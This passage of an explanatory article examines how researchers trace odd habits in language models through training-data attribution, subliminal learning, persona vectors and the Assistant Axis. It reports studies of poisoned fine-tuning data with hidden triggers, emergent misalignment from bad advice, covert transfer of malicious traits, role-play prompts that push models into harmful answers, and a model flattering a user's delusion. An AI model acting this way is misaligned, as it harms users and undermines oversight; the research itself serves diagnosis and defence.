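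A sentence without the pattern can still influence the model. Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked highly had related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which also links a boy to a masculine pronoun. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Dai and colleagues, in which removing influential sentences that the filters had not matched reduced grammatical accuracy more than removing random sentences did.

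Facts were harder to trace. The researchers trained a second model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that appeared together in at least ten sentences. It answered 659 correctly. After the researchers removed the supporting sentences and retrained, the new model still answered 398 of those 659 correctly. It also answered 158 correctly that the model trained before the removal had got wrong.

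These results show that the cause is hard to establish even by retraining. A model can still produce a fact when the sentences that state it are removed from its training data, perhaps by guessing from the names or from related facts. The 158 gains also suggest that some of the 261 losses were accidental, since the two models were each trained only once, with their text in different orders. Sindlinger and colleagues offer another reason for the gains. Removing sentences about Warsaw, for instance, can make "Prague" a more likely answer to a question about the Czech capital.

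For the lost facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact. With K-FAC, about two thirds named only one. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked highly because scaling all gradients to the same length gives more weight to a single mention in a short sentence.

Most of these results depend on a matched wrong answer. The researchers ranked each sentence by its influence on the correct version minus its influence on the incorrect one, which removes whatever the two have in common. Using the correct version alone gave much worse results for "The boy hurt himself" and "I'm not playing anymore". A test of topic drift would need similar pairs, such as two answers to the same question that differ only in whether they mention a goblin.

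### When many documents teach the same thing

A favourite theme probably has many sources, which is a serious problem for attribution. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by inventing facts that no model could have seen. In one task, they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up functions that each return a constant value. They therefore knew which documents had taught each fact, and could vary the number of documents without changing anything else.

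They used 50 facts and measured recall, the share of a fact's documents that a method ranked at the top. The recall of TRAK, a forerunner of TrackStar, fell from about 0.9 when each fact had one document to below 0.1 when each had 50. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A random ranking would score 0.02 in both cases, so a change in the chance baseline does not explain these drops.

Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test questions reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. In a second task, with invented rules for sorting objects, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. Word matching did well throughout because the invented functions had distinctive names.

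Yu and colleagues found two causes. The first is that the usual score averages over all the tokens in a document, while the evidence for a fact is in only a few of them. The second is the standard loss, −ln *p*. Its gradient for a token is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds, by

∇(−ln *p*) = (1 − *p*) ∇(−ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)])

If the model already gives a token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01, so the token hardly counts. At a probability of 0.5, it counts fifty times as much. The standard loss therefore gives the least weight to the parts of a document that the model has learned best.

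The remedy was to replace the loss with the log-odds and keep only the highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with irrelevant documents, a simple gradient method had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, changing the loss raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the tasks, making both changes improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on average.

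The researchers developed the remedy on the same kind of invented facts, so a gain there is not very surprising. A separate test with real facts is more convincing. They removed the documents each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. When they removed the largest number of documents, the new loss increased the fall from 8% to 40% for TRAK. The new loss and token selection together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Token selection made little difference in this test, so the new loss seems to be the more general improvement.

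Both changes could help with mentions of goblins, which take up one or two words in a long text. Token selection may be less useful for spiritual language, where the tone of a whole passage can matter more than any single word.

Even with better scores, the effects of many documents would not simply add up. In the one-number model, suppose the training data are 1, 2, 9 and 9, with a mean of 5.25. Removing one 9 moves the mean to 4, a change of 1.25. Removing both moves it to 1.5, a change of 3.75, which is three times as large. Each 9 looks less important than it is because the other one is still there. Similarly, if ten thousand fantasy stories all train a model to mention goblins, removing any one of them will change almost nothing, even if removing all of them would stop the model from mentioning goblins.

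### Tracing bad behaviour

Some researchers have used attribution to trace unwanted behaviour rather than facts. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) planted a small number of harmful examples in a large set of ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on the mixture. They then tested whether attribution could trace the models' harmful answers back to the planted examples.

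A standard influence function almost completely failed to find the planted examples, which made up at most 3.5% of its top ten. They made up 90–98% of the top ten for LESS, which compares adjusted gradients, and at least 99% for RepT, the study's own method. RepT compares the model's internal state just before an answer begins, along with the change in that state that would make the answer more likely. In a second test, the planted examples taught the models to respond to a hidden trigger. RepT remained almost perfect, while LESS fell to between 6% and 24%.

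These results show that attribution can find a small group of examples that differ sharply from the rest of the training data, such as harmful requests or hidden triggers. Topic drift is harder to trace because a playful answer that mentions a goblin looks much like any other playful answer.

Emergent misalignment is closer to a diffuse habit. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated test questions were misaligned. They ranked the examples by influence, removed a fifth of them and fine-tuned the model again, running each version of the experiment twelve times with different random settings.

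| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

The ranking clearly helped identify which examples mattered. By contrast, removing the examples that a program rated most harmful made no significant difference. Neither an example's length nor its loss predicted its influence well. The most influential examples also varied between models, so a ranking worked best for the model that had produced it.

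But the misaligned behaviour couldn't be traced to a small group of examples. Without the most influential fifth of its training examples, the model still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Training only on low-influence examples also produced a misaligned model. And Paulo and colleagues knew from the start that the bad advice had caused the behaviour, so they only had to rank examples within a known source. A developer investigating drift first has to find the source.

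### From facts to a favourite theme

The experiment on bad advice does provide a practical way to define the target. A fact has one correct answer, but drift is a matter of how often a subject comes up across many answers. Paulo and colleagues collected ten answers to each question, had another model score them and gave each answer a weight equal to its score minus the average. For a habit, the quantity to trace would be

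*f*(*θ*) = Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) ln *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*)

where *y*ᵢ is an answer to the prompt *x*, *s*ᵢ is its score for drift and *s̄* is the average score. Using −*f* in place of *L*(*z*′) turns the influence function into an estimate of which documents support the habit. If two answers out of ten mention goblins and score 1, and the others score 0, the weights are 0.8 and −0.2. They add up to zero, so features common to all ten answers, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

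This takes a lot of computation when the habit is rare. If goblins appear in one answer in 200, most sets of ten answers will contain none, and all the weights in those sets will be zero. Researchers would have to generate many answers or use prompts that bring out the habit.

The obvious alternative to influence functions is to search the training data for particular words. OpenAI has already used word search to find goblins in training data, and Hamilton and Mimno used it for the name Elias. It is much less suited to a theme without a fixed name, such as cosmic unity. It is also much less suited to Claude Mythos Preview's interest in Mark Fisher, if that interest comes from texts about the kind of person who reads him, which may never mention him. Influence functions have an advantage with such indirect evidence, as the sentence about the boy's knee suggests.

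The usefulness of attribution also depends on what causes drift. Attribution is best suited to drift that comes from the training text, because it ranks documents. It is harder to apply to drift that comes from rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so an early change would alter all the answers that follow, whereas the formula assumes a fixed set of examples. At best, attribution could identify the rewarded answers that spread a habit, but it would not explain why they received high scores. If a theme grows during a conversation, attribution could at most help to find the source of the initial leaning. A tendency may also come from training examples that show no sign of it, and then even a correct ranking would be hard to interpret.

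Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one kind of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. Choosing a method this way is a particular risk with topic drift, because almost any result can be made to sound plausible. If a model kept mentioning goblins, a ranking with fantasy novels at the top would convince most readers, whether or not the novels were the cause.

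The best check is to remove the suspected documents and train again. This is practical for habits strengthened in post-training, because researchers can keep the same base model and repeat only the later stages. OLMo 3 would be a good place to start because its training data is public and its stories tend to feature lighthouses. Researchers could make three versions of the post-training data, each with the same number of examples removed. They would choose those examples by influence score for the first version, by searching for words typical of the habit for the second, and at random for the third. They would then repeat post-training several times on each version and count the lighthouses in new stories.

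Nobody appears to have published a test of topic drift that compares removing the examples identified as influential by attribution with removing every story that mentions a lighthouse. If removing the influential examples reduced the lighthouses in the model's output more, attribution would have found causes that a word search cannot find. If both methods worked equally well, there would be little reason to use anything more complicated than a word search, at least for habits that a search term can identify.

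## Why some tendencies leave no readable trace in the training data

Even if an attribution method perfectly ranked training documents by their influence on a habit, the ranking would explain the habit only if a recognisable group of documents caused it and a reader could see how those documents relate to it. There are several reasons to doubt that both conditions usually hold.

### Documents that can replace one another

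Suppose three stories each have an independent 90% chance of teaching a model to use goblins as metaphors.

| Stories in the training text | Chance that the model has the habit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 99% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the three stories lowers the chance by only 0.9 percentage points, but removing all three lowers it by 99.9 points. A method that scores each story by the effect of removing it alone would correctly give all three a score near zero, and a developer could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

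Documents that produce a habit only in combination cause the opposite error. Suppose a model acquires the habit only if it learns from one text to blame software faults on gremlins and from another that playful mentors joke about software faults. Removing either text ends the habit, so each seems responsible for all of it.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit more fairly. It is the average change in the result from adding a document, taken over every possible order of adding the documents, and it gives each of the three stories a third of the credit. But calculating it exactly requires training a separate model for each combination of documents, which means eight models for three stories and more than a billion for thirty.

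Removing documents in groups is more practical, but the results can still be disappointing. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small model that sometimes wrote toxic text. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on this behaviour reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

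Coalson and colleagues then looked for influential tokens instead of whole documents. They penalised about 2% of the tokens during pretraining, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. This suggests that the cause was less diffuse than the document scores had indicated. However, a penalty trains a model away from certain text, so it could reduce toxicity even if those tokens had not caused it.

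### What a model learns from related text

A model can also learn a pattern from text that does not contain it. Sindlinger and colleagues review earlier experiments that removed a construction from the training text. Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days", in which "a" unusually precedes a plural noun. Their models still learned the construction, apparently from related ones. Patil and colleagues filtered a range of grammatical patterns out of a Wikipedia corpus of 83 million words and reached a similar conclusion.

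But indirect evidence is not always enough. Oba and colleagues inserted invented words into training sentences and found that models learned their grammar from direct examples but not from indirect ones. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed four patterns, related text did not make up for three of them. A developer therefore cannot assume in advance that indirect evidence will be enough, or that it won't.

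In topic drift, a model may learn a theme indirectly more easily than a particular word. A model that never read the word "goblin" could hardly use it, but it could still learn from stories about imps and jokes about haunted printers that playful writers blame small creatures for faults. It might then write about trolls. OpenAI's list of tics also included ogres, raccoons and pigeons, which fits a habit broader than any one word. If the habit is that broad, removing every text about goblins would change the words the model uses without removing the cause. Nobody appears to have tested this.

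### A cause that holds only on average

Training involves chance because the random seed can determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the effect of removing a single example is highly sensitive to such choices.

Averaging over many runs helps, but it quickly becomes expensive. Suppose that a habit's rate varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation *σ*, and that a document changes the average rate by *d*. If a researcher trains *n* models with the document and *n* without it, the standard error of the difference is *σ*√(2/*n*). For *d* to be at least twice that,

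*n* ≥ 8*σ*²/*d*²

Suppose we try to detect a document's effect by comparing models trained with and without it. If the effect is a tenth of the variation between runs, we need 800 models of each kind. If it is a hundredth, we need 80,000 of each.

Averaging a story's effect over several training runs can also hide real differences between them. A story might start a habit in one run out of five and have no effect in the others, perhaps because the model had already learned something similar before it was trained on the story. The average effect is enough for a developer who wants to keep the habit out of the next model, but explaining why the present model has the habit requires knowing what happened in its particular run. Repeating that run with the same seed but without the story would show whether the story started the habit in that run, though the result might not hold for another seed.

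In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned models to continue lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming a particular favourite animal, such as the elephant. They then trained a new copy of the original model on the same lists but skipped the numbers that pushed against that animal. This could change the animal the model named. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between seeds and data orders for the same training recipe.

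A reader could not have noticed any connection between the numbers and elephants. Attribution did identify which numbers to skip, but a list of them would not have explained the preference to anyone.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Long and Paulo built on a 2025 discovery by Cloud and colleagues, who called it subliminal learning. A teacher model that has a preference writes text unrelated to it, and a student model trained on that text acquires the preference. In an example from Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, a teacher with a preference for owls completed sequences of whole numbers, and a student trained on those sequences then named the owl as its favourite animal.

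In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. They gave the teacher a system prompt stating that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining examples without showing it the teacher's prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 ways, 100 times each.

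The table shows how often student models mentioned wolves after learning from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The original model's rate was 8.9%. The researchers varied the ordinary system prompt that introduced the student as Qwen or ChatGPT.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
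| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The fairest comparison is within a column, because the test prompt affects how often a model mentions wolves. In each column, the rate is highest when the training prompt matches the test prompt, although the difference is small when the test uses no prompt. A developer who tested the ChatGPT-trained student only with the Qwen prompt would have found no sign of its very strong preference.

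Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected inadequate filtering had left hidden references to the animal in the data. Alex Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones were associated with a trait. Cloud's team also took numbers written by teachers that gave malicious answers and removed those with known negative associations, such as 666 and 911. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave more unethical and dangerous answers.

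The strongest evidence against a hidden reference to owls in the numbers is that the effect largely depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same model. If the numbers had contained a code for "owl" that any model could learn, a student built from a different model should have learned it too.

### Why the starting point matters

A theoretical result explains why a shared starting point helps. Suppose that the teacher and the student begin with the same parameters, and that acquiring the preference moves the teacher's parameters by Δ. On unrelated prompts, the teacher's outputs then change by approximately *J*Δ, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its parameters move by

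*δ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* sets the size of the step. To find out whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply the two movements:

Δ · *δ* = *η* |*J*Δ|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step points partly towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs used for training. The student moves towards the teacher in general, including in ways that are never mentioned in the training text. If the student starts from different parameters, *J* also differs, and matching the same outputs can require a change unrelated to the teacher's.

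Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that this guarantee covers only the first step. Over many steps, the student can match the teacher's outputs while moving in other directions. They also show that the unrelated outputs may reveal too little for the student to pick up the teacher's tendency. In one test, they trained small image classifiers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students only on the classifiers' outputs for handwritten digits. When the classifiers were convolutional networks, a standard design for images, almost none of the confusion passed to the students.

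In language models, the preference seems to pass through a simple change in the activations, the values a model computes as it processes text. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured the average change that a prompt about loving cats caused in the teacher's activations. They then removed the prompt and added this change directly, a technique called steering. Students trained on the numbers the steered teacher generated still acquired the preference. When the researchers kept the prompt but cancelled the change, almost none of the preference passed to the students.

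The student's own activations moved in a similar direction during training. As a control, Blank and colleagues trained another student on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, and that student's activations moved little in this direction. Undoing the movement in the first student removed more than half of its preference, so this mechanism explains much but not all of the effect.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues found the signal mainly at a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would write different next tokens. Excluding those positions from training mostly prevented the preference from transferring. The training data therefore contained a trace of the preference, but finding it required the models as well as the text.

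### How easily the effect disappears

Subliminal learning is fragile in open models. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. The preference transferred best when the added set was medium-sized. Neither they nor Blank and colleagues found any transfer when they trained all the model's parameters. Both teams used about 10,000 examples, so training all the parameters might still transfer a preference with more data or different settings.

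Even the successful demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). A developer would normally mix one teacher's answers with a lot of other data, which might weaken the effect further.

The transfer can also occur in reinforcement learning, though the effects so far are small. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. Compared with a student whose judge preferred a different animal, the student shifted reliably towards its own judge's animal in 17 of 46 usable settings. In one comparison of sloths and lemurs, 14 of 16 repetitions moved in the expected direction. The relative probability of the two names shifted by about 18%, but the student's choices hardly changed.

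No published case of topic drift in a released model has been traced to subliminal learning, but the conditions for it could arise when a developer trains a model on answers from another version built on the same base model. In the goblin case, OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data. If a model with a preference for goblins had written some of the remaining answers, and the new model had the same base model, part of that preference might in principle have passed to the new model despite the filter.

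### Training data that outsiders cannot search

Most people who notice topic drift cannot use these methods because leading developers do not publish their training data. Even when developers release a model's parameters for anyone to download, many do not release its training text.

The web also contains a growing amount of text written by models, as the sudden rise of "delves" in biomedical abstracts suggests. This makes it harder to tell where a habit began. Hamilton and Mimno found the name Elias in 26.5% of the stories that models wrote. If such models wrote a tenth of the stories in a new training set, Elias would appear in about 2.7% of all the stories in that set, even if no human author had ever used the name. Researchers using attribution might then correctly identify a story on a blog as a source of the habit, although an earlier model had written it.

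Fully open models such as OLMo avoid part of this problem. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long passages of a model's answer that occur word for word in OLMo's public training data, gives preference to the more unusual ones and shows the documents that contain them. It searches a prebuilt index, so it takes seconds, whereas influence functions require far more computation.

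For topic drift, OLMoTrace would be most useful if a model repeated a stock sentence about a lighthouse keeper. It would be much less useful for a new metaphor about a goblin in a spreadsheet, which might share only a few common words with any document. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since the model could have learned the same sentence elsewhere. The main advantage of an open model is that researchers can also retrain it without the matching documents.

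### What full access would solve

The goblin investigation is the best evidence that the cause of a tendency can sometimes be found. OpenAI had access to the rewards and the model's training answers, and it found a likely cause without ranking millions of documents because one reward had affected a great many answers. Outsiders looking for causes of this kind are limited mainly by their lack of access to that data.

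Full access would also let outsiders search the training text and remove suspicious groups of documents. It would only partly solve the problem of text written by models, because a developer can record its own models' answers but cannot reliably identify all the web text written by other models.

Even the developer would have trouble tracing a habit to particular documents when those documents can replace one another or related text teaches the same habit. The developer can measure the combined effect of a group of documents by retraining without them, but must first guess which documents belong together. This may be one reason OpenAI could identify the reward without explaining why its model wrote about goblins in the first place. Chance would also still affect the result, and more computing power would only make the estimate of the average more precise.

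When investigating subliminal learning, access to the model matters more than access to the training text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* presents a way to identify an acquired trait from the changes to the student's parameters, without examining the training data. But the student's trait may differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with various favourite colours, animals and cities. In 75.3% of 900 tests, the probability of some other answer grew by a larger factor than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, students of a teacher that favoured emerald could shift more towards green, so an investigator who looked for a teacher that favoured green would be looking for the wrong model.

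## What can be measured inside a model as it drifts

Researchers can look for the cause of drift in a model's activations instead of its training data. In May 2024 Anthropic altered the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet to cause topic drift on purpose, and put that version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* explains that researchers had found millions of features in the model, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to concepts a person can name. One feature became active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture of it. When the researchers strengthened that feature, the model brought up the bridge in most of its replies. For example, it suggested spending $10 on the bridge toll and wrote a love story about a car eager to cross the bridge.

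The researchers had not added a system prompt or trained the model further, so the stronger feature must have caused the drift. This means a change in the activations is enough to make a model return to one subject. But nobody deliberately strengthened a goblin feature in ChatGPT. To show that natural drift works the same way, researchers would have to find an unusually active feature in an unaltered model, weaken it and see whether the drift stopped.

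### How to find a direction

Researchers can also look for a topic or trait without a ready-made list of features. A model processes text in steps called layers, and after each layer it has a list of thousands of numbers for every token. If we treat each list as the coordinates of a point, a topic may correspond to a direction in which the point moves.

To find the direction, researchers collect some answers that contain the topic and some that don't. They average the activations in each group and subtract:

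*v* = (average *h* with the topic) − (average *h* without it)

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer.

Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that two answers with goblins have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two answers without goblins have (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), so

*v* = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4)

This direction has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing it by its length gives *u* = (0.6, 0.8). An answer's score, called its projection, is 0.6 times its first activation plus 0.8 times its second. The average answer without goblins scores 2.8, and the average answer with goblins scores 7.8. A new answer with activations (4, 3) scores 4.8, which is 40% of the way from the first average to the second.

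The next step is to test the direction by steering the model with a multiple of it:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

With *α* = 0.6, the activations (4, 3) become (5.8, 5.4), and the score rises to 7.8, the average for answers with goblins. If the model now mentions goblins more often, the direction affects the topic. A negative *α* should make the model mention them less often.

The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two groups. If the answers with goblins are also more playful, *v* mixes goblins with playfulness, and steering with it will change both.

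### Directions that accompany a topic without causing it

Suppose the chance of the word "goblin" depends only on the first number in the example, and the second number measures how playful the answer is. The second number detects goblins better, because the two groups differ by 4 in it and by only 3 in the first. But changing the second number would not change how often the model mentions goblins.

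Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why some directions have much more effect than others. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small push along *v*, this probability changes by approximately

σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

*Jv* is the change in the model's scores for all next tokens, and *r* is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor measures how much the output responds to the direction. The second measures how easily the concept can become more likely at this point in the text, and the third measures whether the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

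The second factor equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), where *P* is the current probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when *P* is 50%, about 0.1 when *P* is 1%, and 0.01 when *P* is 0.01%. Steering towards goblins should therefore work much better where a creature metaphor is already plausible than in a tax calculation.

In tests on four models and 50 concepts, a low first factor reduced the effect by 84% and a low second factor by 95%. A poorly aligned direction could suppress its own concept. When steering was weak enough to leave the text fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely.

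Shafran and Geva also found that linear probes, simple programs trained to detect a concept from the activations, often pick directions with little effect on the output. Restricting the probes to directions that the rest of the model responds to improved steering by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and made detection only 3% less accurate.

An individual feature can be active without affecting the model's answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results from May, describes two features that both became active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected mainly to later features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. When the researchers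 asked for the code for green and suppressed this feature, the model gave the code for blue.

To test whether such connections help predict which features will steer a model, the researchers put together ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 rank the features in each group using different kinds of information about them. In the table, a score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

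| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Researchers usually name a feature from the texts that activate it, but here those texts were hardly better than guessing. The connections helped, though ten groups are a small sample and even the best result is far from 0. A feature labelled "goblins" may therefore only register that goblins have come up. Researchers have to steer with it to find out whether it makes the model mention goblins.

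### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues applied the subtraction to character traits and called the results persona vectors. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure. Researchers start with a trait's name and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A language model then writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The researchers average its activations over each answer, take the difference between the two groups' averages, and keep the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

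A developer could use the result to monitor a model during training. Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by fine-tuning, and proposed steering during training to prevent them (as described in Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, *The Assistant Axis*, 2026). *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) uses seven persona vectors to compare ways of training a model to give advice. It reports large shifts in traits after training the model to imitate example answers, but only small ones after a form of reinforcement learning. A reward can evidently change how a model answers while barely changing these measures of its character.

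Lambert says in *Lecture 13* that traits change almost in proportion to the steering strength *α*, but according to the textbook, the upper limit isn't well established and a stronger push may eventually weaken the effect. Text quality also suffers as steering gets stronger. Shafran and Geva found that substantial probability moved to previously unlikely words only when the push was strong enough to make the text much less fluent. A steered model that suddenly talks about strange things may therefore just be malfunctioning, so researchers need to check that its answers still make sense.

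### When the directions form

If post-training only selects a character, directions for traits should already exist in the base model. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for directions for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour in 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Because a base model does not reliably follow a system prompt, they described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in situations such as finding a neighbour's wallet.

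Researchers could extract usable vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model could not write coherently enough for the method to work. Vectors from these early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, although their directions were still far from the final ones. On a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, the earliest vectors scored about 0.3 against those from the end of pretraining.

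Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses these traits and does not create them. The evidence is strong for evil in OLMo, where steering worked early. But in Apertus, vectors for evil extracted before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining hardly affected the finished assistant. Humour, the trait closest to playful talk of goblins, had barely emerged in OLMo by the end of pretraining. Steering a finished model also shows only that it can still express a trait, which may play no part in its ordinary answers.

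### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues used the same method to map many characters and locate the Assistant among them. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost. In each role, the model answered 240 questions under five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. After discarding answers that didn't express the role, they averaged the activations for each role.

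The main difference among the roles was how much they resembled the default Assistant. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at the other. The researchers therefore defined an Assistant Axis at each layer:

*v* = (average for the default Assistant) − (average for the other roles)

Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told it was a debugger and then asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". When steered away from the Assistant, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. This resembles Claude's claim to be wearing a navy blue blazer. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose.

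The axis also had an effect in base models. When Lu and colleagues steered two of them towards the Assistant and gave them unfinished sentences such as "My job is to", the models more often continued them as therapists or consultants and less often described a spiritual or religious purpose. Spiritual language therefore seems to be connected with distance from the Assistant even before post-training. This may help explain why conversations between copies of a model end in spiritual language, but the researchers did not measure such conversations.

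The directions that separate the roles accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations across 18,777 chat answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest has to do with content and sentence structure, so a model could change the subject completely without moving far along the axis.

### Which conversations moved the models

To study drift, the researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. In all three models, coding and writing kept the activations close to the Assistant, while emotional problems and the philosophy of AI moved them much further away. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation tended to keep a model in character, but distressed messages and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away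 from the Assistant.

The latest user message predicted much of a reply's position on the axis, with an *R*² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is a perfect prediction. It predicted little of the change from the previous reply (*R*² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. However, they predicted it from the message alone, so they cannot tell how much the previous position also matters. A user's message also depends on the replies before it, especially when the user is another model.

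Models can drift out of character even while coding. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations and found substantial drift in some models, mainly in how they described themselves and in their tone. Condensing the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift. The study measured the models' answers, not their activations, but its results suggest that 15 turns may be too few to show what happens during a long working session.

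Drift can also be abrupt. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found two features in the small model Gemma 3 4B that were usually active when it told stories or played a character, but rarely when it answered as the Assistant. One was active in 4.3% of the Assistant's answers, but in 23% when users expressed stress and 16.2% when they expressed anger. Some of these answers included stage directions and theatrical language. Weakening the features restored the Assistant's usual manner. In longer conversations, Gemma switched abruptly to this theatrical mode, whereas Llama 3.1 8B drifted into it over several turns. A gradual build-up during conversation could explain Llama's behaviour but not Gemma's.

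### Holding a model near the Assistant

If movement along the Assistant Axis contributes to bad behaviour, preventing it should help. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which changes the activations only when their projection falls below a set minimum, *τ*:

*h*′ = *h* − *u* × min(*h*·*u* − *τ*, 0)

Here *u* is the axis scaled to length 1. Suppose *u* is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier example, and the minimum *τ* is 3. Activations of (1, 0.5) have a projection of 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, which is 2 below the minimum. Capping adds 2*u*, or (1.2, 1.6), to give (2.2, 2.1), whose projection is 3. Capping doesn't change activations that already project above 3, whereas ordinary steering would push them further along the axis, whether or not the model had drifted.

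The researchers tested capping on prompts that tell a model to play a character willing to help with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same kinds of requests were made without a character. Capping eight layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose these settings after comparing many on the same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

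The researchers also replayed several conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". With capping, Qwen gave more measured answers to the same messages. This is good evidence that the model's position on the axis contributes to the behaviour. It is less clear how capping would affect a harmless habit such as mentioning goblins, since a model can do that while still behaving recognisably as an assistant.

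### The features behind emergent misalignment

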